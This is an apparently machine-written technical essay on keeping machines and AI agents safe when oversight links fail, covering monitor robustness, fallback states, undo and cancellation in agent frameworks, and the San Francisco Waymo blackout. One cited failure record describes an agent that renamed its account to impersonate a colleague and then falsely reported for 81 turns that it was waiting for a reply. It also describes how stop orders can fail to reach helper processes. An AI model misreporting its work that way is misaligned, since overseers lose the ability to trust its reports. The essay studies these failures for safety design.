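The controller can detect a gap in sequence numbers only when a later message arrives, so it can't use them to tell that the latest message is missing. Expiry times work for permissions to move, but orders to stop should usually stand until the overseer withdraws them.

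Signing messages does not stop an attacker from blocking them. Cai and Phan point out that an attacker can push a system into its safe mode by delaying or dropping messages, and that this is hard to distinguish from a bad network. They look for signs of interference by comparing the delays of messages sent at almost the same time between the same two regions. Over one day, on 18 routes between sites in US states, the typical difference in delay between successive packets was less than 1 ms, and on every route 99.9% of the differences were below 5.2 ms. A message that takes much longer than one sent at almost the same time on the same route has therefore probably been delayed on purpose.

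Once a computer has delayed or dropped too many messages between regions, GeoShield temporarily bars it from sending them. This limits how often one compromised computer can force a needless switch to safe mode. If delays are less regular than expected, the system may switch more often than necessary, but its safety guarantee still holds.

The method suits dedicated networks with stable routes. A moving robot's radio link varies more, and a jammer can block all its messages, leaving none to compare. GeoShield isn't designed to withstand jamming. A second link on a different frequency might help, but a robot with no working link can't tell whether the cause is a jammer or a thick wall, so its default behavior has to be acceptable in both cases.

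### Which sensors can the monitor trust?

A verified fallback can avoid a collision without the link, but its monitor needs correct measurements. Signatures don't guarantee that the measurements are correct, because they show only where a reading came from.

Suppose two sensors measure a robot's distance from a wall, and one of them may be corrupted. If they report 1 m and 5 m, the monitor cannot tell which is correct. With a third sensor it can, because two of the three will agree. To tolerate q corrupted sensors of the same kind, the monitor needs 2q + 1 sensors, so that removing any 2q would still leave one.

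Al-Eryani extends this to sensors that measure different things, where the monitor can calculate one quantity from several others. The monitor keeps its guarantee against q corrupted channels (streams of measurements) only if it could still recover the safety-relevant output after removing any 2q channels. The number is 2q because, when the channels disagree, the monitor may be unable to distinguish q corrupted channels from q uncorrupted ones. This condition assumes noiseless measurements and a monitor that interrupts the policy only when the machine has actually left its permitted range.

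The condition is easier to meet because it covers only the safety-relevant output, so the monitor needs the quantities in its safety rule rather than the machine's full state. In a simulated ring of six mobile cells, the monitor tolerated one corrupted channel when the rule concerned overload in every cell, and three when it concerned only the total load. A designer can therefore gain protection by stating the rule as narrowly as safety allows.

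Trusted sensors can help even more. The ring has six channels based on reports from phones, which outsiders can influence, and some counters inside the base stations, which they can't. With two counters, the monitor tolerates one corrupted channel. Adding a third lets it tolerate errors in all six phone channels at once, because three counters alone determine the load in every cell.

It isn't obvious where to put trusted sensors. The network tolerated two corrupted channels with two counters in neighbouring cells, but only one with the counters on opposite sides of the ring. Al-Eryani warns that another network could give the opposite result, so designers should calculate the placement. A method based on the network's structure checked a simulated network of 500 cells in about three minutes.

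When the robot approaches a door, the monitor needs the robot's speed and distance from the door. The designer should make sure trusted sensors can supply both by themselves, for example wheel sensors and a rangefinder wired directly to the monitor. Extra cameras that send their images through the policy's computer would add much less protection.

Real measurements are noisy, and then no monitor can fully separate the possible states. A cautious monitor considers every state consistent with its readings and switches to the fallback if any of them is too close to danger. Al-Eryani proves that it keeps the machine safe as long as the noise stays within a known limit v. The policy, however, can run without needless interruptions only if

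γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

where γ measures how clearly a safety-relevant change shows up in the channels that remain, τ₀ is the level up to which the policy should be free to run, and τ is the level at which the monitor switches. In the simulated network, γ was 0.913 and the gap between the levels was 0.1, so the condition held for noise up to about 0.046. Above that, the machine stays safe but may spend much of its time under the fallback.

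Someone who can push the readings near the switching level can still force the fallback to take over, so the result protects safety but can't guarantee that the machine keeps working. The proofs use a simplified linear model and assume that the same channels stay corrupted.

A monitor that reads only messages from the agents it supervises can't tolerate any corruption, because it has no independent measurement. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five agents by how well their reports agreed. It caught an agent that was wrong, cutting that agent's trust score from 1.00 to 0.02. But when all five agents reasoned correctly from misleading data, none scored below 0.48, even as the system left its safe limits. An overseer who relies on a robot's own reports to decide whether to renew its permission has a similar problem.

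### How the four approaches cope with silence

The verified local controller avoids most of the problem because it keeps the robot away from the wall whether an order is late, lost or was never sent, provided that its sensors meet Al-Eryani's condition. But it can't replace a lost order that was based on something its sensors don't measure, such as the wrong medicine.

An aircraft with an agreed plan needs a rule for declaring the link lost, but it doesn't need to know why the link was lost. A shorter lost-link decision time gives faster detection but more false alarms, and a false alarm usually causes only a detour. The weakness is that the aircraft follows the same plan whether an antenna has failed or someone has jammed the link to block an order to land.

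Stopping on silence is the best option here because the machine does the same thing whether a stop order is late or missing, so it never has to determine which. This approach also causes needless stops, including any that a jammer triggers, so it suits only machines that can stop without much harm.

The sceptics' concern depends on whether the policy can detect a stall. It can't detect one from ordinary silence, but it can from missing heartbeats, so designers should send heartbeats only to the timing circuit. Stalls are still hard to hide from a policy that often asks for approval, because it can detect them from its own unanswered requests.

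## Is there a safe state to fall back to, for one machine and for a fleet?

A hospital robot in a wide corridor can nearly always stop without doing harm. Whether other machines can stop safely depends on where they are and what they are halfway through doing. For a fleet, it also depends on how many stop at once.

### What a halt leaves behind

| Machine | After the halt | What gets worse with time |
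| --- | --- | --- |
| Base station aborting a handover | The phone stays on its old cell | The signal fades as the phone moves away |
| Aircraft | Nothing stable; it has to land | Fuel or battery runs down |
| Car in traffic | A stationary car, perhaps in a live lane | Traffic builds up behind it |
| Software agent | A task half done | People and programs act on the unfinished result |

Falling back is easiest for the base station, because aborting a handover leaves the call as it was. An aircraft has no such state to return to, so aviation relies on lost-link plans.

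A safe state also seems easy to find for a car, because it can stop within seconds almost anywhere. Engineers call the state it falls back to a minimal risk condition. The California DMV's draft testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), define this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The definition doesn't mention where the car stops, so a car standing in a junction might qualify. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the engineering standard to set a minimum for this condition. On this view, a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 (cars that still need a person ready to take over), not level 4 (cars that don't).

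### A software agent halfway through a task

A software agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a file system or a payment service. It can stop computing at once without harming anything. The difficulty is the state of whatever it was changing. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's order database to a new server:

| Step | If the agent stops after this step | How to undo the step |
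| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Copy the database to the new server | The shop runs as before but pays for two servers | Delete the copy |
| 2. Send new orders to the new server | The shop runs, but the old database is out of date | Send orders to the old server again and copy across those taken meanwhile |
| 3. Email customers a new web address | The shop runs | Send a correction; nobody can recall the first email |
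| 4. Delete the old database | The shop depends on the new server alone | Impossible without a backup |

The shop works after every step, so the agent can safely stop between steps. Stopping partway through step 2 is worse, because some web pages would send orders to one server and some to the other. Programmers avoid such halfway states with atomic updates, which take effect completely or not at all. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) proves that, in its design, a restart never leaves part of an atomic update in place. The proof covers the records of the program that runs the agent, but an outside company's server may not guarantee this.

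The agent's context, the text it has accumulated so far, is easy to restore because the system can cut it back to an earlier point. *Revisable by Design* (2026) contrasts this with the outside world, which can be only partly restored. It classifies actions by how reversible they are, from those that change nothing, such as reading a file, to those that have no remedy or only a prohibitively burdensome one.

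A designer can use this classification to decide where to require approval. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes requiring explicit authorisation for any action that nobody can compensate for. The shop's agent could then do the copying alone but would need permission to send the email and to delete the old database, the step at which it leaves the recoverable set. If the overseer's reply stalled, the agent would wait at the end of step 2, with the shop working and everything so far still reversible. It could probably wait there for an hour, whereas the robot approaching a door had a second or two.

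### Checkpoints and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state that the program can return to later. *ACRFence* (2026) describes what can go wrong if an agent returns to a checkpoint after making a payment. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it may request it again. An ordinary program would retry with the same reference number, and the bank would reject the duplicate. A language model rewrites the request and may generate a new reference number, in which case the bank pays twice. *ACRFence* lists reported problems with side effects in 12 agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. One remedy is to have ordinary code choose the reference number and store it outside the checkpoint before the agent sends anything.

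*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps a memory of the abandoned attempt so that the agent can learn from it. Such a system can restore only what it controls, so it cannot undo changes at the bank.

Returning to an earlier state also doesn't help if the agent then repeats the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse the full records of 95 failed runs. In 35 of them, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. These counts are only a rough guide to agents that handle money or servers, because they depend on the model's judgement and most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions.

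In one of their examples, an agent stalled with no deadline. It needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner, but it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's context would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

For changes that a checkpoint can't reverse, engineers use compensating actions. Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced the method for databases in 1987 and called it a saga. Each step has a matching action that reverses its effect. If a task fails after n steps, the system runs

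undo n, undo n − 1, …, undo 1

The sequence matters because if the shop deleted the new server's database before sending orders back to the old one, it would lose every order taken since the switch. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply the method to agents. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the task, and STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse.

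Undoing work means taking more actions after the order to stop. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, lets an interrupted agent observe, hold, cancel queued work, save a checkpoint, report, and ask to resume, but not make further changes until someone clears the interruption. The shop's agent therefore couldn't reverse step 2 on its own authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of undoing work to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs. A separate undo program with its own permission would be the software counterpart of a fallback controller, if it is simple enough to verify.

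Even a good undo program may not be able to reverse one agent's work in isolation. If one agent changes the shop's prices and another sends invoices based on them, restoring the prices leaves the invoices wrong. Few systems have such a program. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, finds that rollback is the rarest of the capabilities it examines, and that reversing outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

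### Work that outlives the stop

Agents often hand work to other programs, and stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop those programs. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the controls of several frameworks with small programs that used no language model. In some tests, a tool changed something after the framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout. These failures recurred in frameworks from different teams, so they are unlikely to be one programmer's mistake.

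*Airlock* (2026), a proposal for containing bad outputs, compares the frameworks' controls. Under A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, the receiver attempts a cancellation "but success is not guaranteed". Under MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, the receiver may ignore a cancellation request. The paper concludes that stopping work under way mostly depends on cooperation, and that only killing a process forces it to stop.

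The problem grows quickly when helpers can start helpers. If an agent starts three, each of those starts three more, and each of those starts another three, there are 39 in all. Suppose each stop message has a 95% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that every helper stops is

0.95³⁹ ≈ 0.14

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore calls for reliable tracking of every process that an agent has started or delegated. Another option is to give each helper a permission that expires. The helpers then stop no later than t + L + ε + S, as before, but S is now the time a helper needs to finish or abandon its current step, so keeping S short requires short steps.

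If nobody can recall the work, the receiver can still refuse the result. In *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), when a user changes an instruction while an agent is working, the server revokes the old run's authority, so anything that run produces later has no effect. The O-RAN node applies the same principle when it rejects late commands. Refusal works only if the receiver checks, and a bank has no reason to check whether a customer's agent still has its overseer's authorisation.

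A late approval can also restart a task that the overseer has since stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) requires a stop to withdraw every open approval request and block any new tool or model request. Its software passed tests of these rules, but one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and the developers found no cause. In another case, a run killed just before it was ready to handle the signal left its command running. Faults like these depend on exact timing, so developers have to repeat a stop test many times to find them.

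The EU's AI Act requires a system to halt in a safe state. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that whether an agent has done so depends on where someone stopped it and what each part of the system preserved. For example, shutting down the server does not reverse completed payments or prevent someone from restarting the program elsewhere.

### The San Francisco blackout

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account of the blackout of 20 December 2025. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the area that had lost power. A car that requested confirmation from a remote worker that it could cross a dark junction waited for an answer with no time limit.

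The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments. This timeline combines the two:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| From 12:00 | Lights go dark; Waymo's cars cross without notable trouble for some hours |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car |
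| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation climb far above normal and replies slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stationary Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire, and the city tells driverless-car companies to avoid the area |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold to Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew |
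| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports |

Suspending the service prevented new trips but didn't clear the cars already in the streets.

Waymo's cars logged 1,593 stops of 120 seconds or more in the area. In over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people retrieved it. The transportation authority SFCTA reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that must be a count of stops, since only 829 cars were there.

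Waymo reasonably cautions that the total includes stops that didn't happen at dark lights. Some may have been due to congestion, other drivers or an ordinary merge. Waymo says only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. But the filing also omits how long the stops lasted, so the total counts a three-minute wait the same as a fifty-minute one. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that the company had at first declined to give even the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets.

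The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city documented at least four cases in which first responders moved Waymo's cars, while Waymo was aware of two. The city accepts that it can't cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout in its records, and says that its staff probably left many incidents unreported because they had more urgent work.

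Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune that this looked more like an "operational management failure" than a software fault. He thought that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble, and that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

### Why the queue grew

The filing gives neither the number of remote workers nor the number of requests, so the figures here are only an illustration. Suppose 20 workers each take half a minute to answer a request. Together they can answer μ = 40 a minute. If λ requests arrive each minute and λ is greater than μ, then after t minutes there are (λ − μ)t requests in the queue, and a new one has to wait

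(λ/μ − 1)t

minutes. At 50 requests a minute, the wait grows by 15 seconds every minute. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the first overload and the suspension, it is almost 14 minutes. It keeps growing without limit for as long as the overload lasts, even though the workers are answering as fast as before.

In a real fleet, one thing does limit the queue. A car that is waiting sends no further requests. Suppose N cars each drive for Z minutes between requests, and c workers take s minutes per answer. Once all the workers are busy, each car gets an answer every Ns/c minutes, so it stands still for

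Ns/c − Z

minutes per request. With the same 20 workers and Z = 10 minutes:

| Cars in the area | Standing time per request (min) | Share of the fleet standing still |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 600 | 5 | 33% |
| 800 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 30 | 75% |

Ignoring random bunching, the workers can keep up with about 420 cars. Every car follows the same rule at every fleet size, but waiting for confirmation is a cautious default that delays a car by half a minute in a fleet of 100 and stops half the cars in a fleet of 800.

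This problem doesn't show up on ordinary days. If each of 800 cars needed help 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 40 would need it at any moment, and 60 workers would be enough 99.9% of the time. In a blackout, every car may need help at once for the same reason, so the calculation no longer holds.

The order in which cars get answers also matters. Smith noticed from pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. An answer doesn't help a car that can't move until the one in front gets its own, so a system that treats each car separately can do worse than you would expect from its staffing. Smith also raised the possibility, without evidence either way, that the power cut had disrupted wireless communications.

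### Asking less, or waiting less

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At a city hearing in March, a Waymo director said that cars told of an outage don't need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights at all (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also now warns staff when such requests rise suddenly.

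In the example, if the 800 cars sent requests a quarter as often, they would send about 20 a minute, half of what the workers could answer, and the queue would disappear. But this fix covers only one cause, and a flood or an earthquake would prompt different questions. The outage notice is also a remote message, so a car that lost its link before receiving it would behave as it did before the fix.

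A deadline would cover more causes. If each car waited at most a minute and then treated the light as a four-way stop, it would stand still for no more than one minute in eleven, so at most 9% of the fleet would be waiting, whatever the fleet's size. The car would also have to cancel its request, or the workers would waste time on cars that had left.

Whether that default is safe depends on why the car sent the request. Waymo says its cars can recognise dead traffic lights confidently in most contexts, but they presumably send requests most often in contexts where they can't. In those, a better default might be to turn off the main road and park. The car is much more likely to be able to do this if it looks for a space while it waits, before it enters the junction.

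### Other fleets that stopped

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. One passenger spent nearly two hours on a journey that usually takes 20 minutes, mostly stuck on an elevated ring road. After half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought a broken link between the cars and their control system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the police suspected a system failure and were still investigating.

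If Zhu is right, the cars stopped in place when they lost the link. The police reported no injuries, though videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting some of the cars. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over. China then suspended new permits for highly automated cars and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

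Waiting can also use up the energy a machine needs to move away. During holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A stationary car with its computers running is therefore in a safe state only for a limited time, much like an aircraft circling at a loiter point.

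A fault in shared software can spread across a fleet even when the remote link is working. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Before the recall, California had barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo had then suspended interstate driving across the country. Shared software also makes repair quick, because the company can correct every car with one update (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

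### Rules for cars that lose contact

The United States had no federal safety law for driverless cars as of May 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*), so the states set most of the rules. California adopted new rules on 28 April. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must monitor the link to each driverless car continuously, using a redundant network, and describe what the car can do if the link fails or degrades. It must also describe how the car would come to a controlled stop, away from active lanes "to the extent practicable", after a dangerous failure of the driving system.

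These provisions require companies to explain what their vehicles do by default when communication stops, but leave the choice to them. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the explanation is part of the permit application, along with a safety case that the state will assess on its substance.

The rules are more exact about the companies' remote staff. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds, far less than the earlier 53 minutes. They must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of a message from emergency officials. The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, which won't reach a car that has no link and can't be followed by one stuck behind other cars.

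The rules also don't set a number of remote workers. The January draft of the testing rules requires each company to describe how it decides the number that must be available. A company could answer with a calculation like the one above for independent requests, and state regulators would have to notice that it fails in a blackout, when requests aren't independent.

Companies must now also report each immobilisation, including how long it lasted and whether several of their cars stopped together. But according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it. More than 96% of the blackout stops ended with the car driving on, so most stops in a similar event would probably not appear in these reports. The utilities commission collects data on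 two-minute stops, but Waymo has claimed confidentiality for its regular reports.

The power to limit a company's fleet size may be more useful. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* lists it among the state's new enforcement tools. On the queueing figures, the number of cars that can safely wait for help depends directly on how many people can help them. For much the same reason, San Francisco has asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet.

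### How the four views fared

Supporters of a verified local controller would have expected the cars to avoid collisions during the blackout, and the city did complain about blocked roads rather than collisions. But apparently either stopping in front of an ambulance wasn't marked as unsafe, or the cars had no way to move once they were there.

The aviation view held up best on cars. Its supporters had argued that a machine shouldn't stop wherever its link fails, and that other people need to know its plan. The Wuhan stoppage supports the first point if the link was the cause, and the dispatchers' calls support the second. But aviation plans usually cover one aircraft at a time. If 800 cars all pulled over, they would need nearly 5 km of free kerb, at 6 m each.

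Stopping when remote commands stop arriving did badly on roads. Its advocates had limited it to machines that can stop without much harm. Hundreds of cars stopping in the same district fail that condition, even though one car stopping in a quiet street meets it, so the condition has to apply to the whole fleet. Stopping by default suits software agents better, as long as their permission to act expires between steps and something else can finish or undo their work.

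There is no documented sign in any of these events that a learned policy responded to the state of its link, which is the sceptics' main worry. Waymo's cars waited because its engineers had designed them to, and they could find that rule and change it. The November recall is closer to the sceptics' concern. A police officer's raised hand is an order to stop that needs no radio link, but a car can obey it only if its own driving system recognises the gesture. A separate timer or brake circuit therefore can't guarantee that the car obeys.
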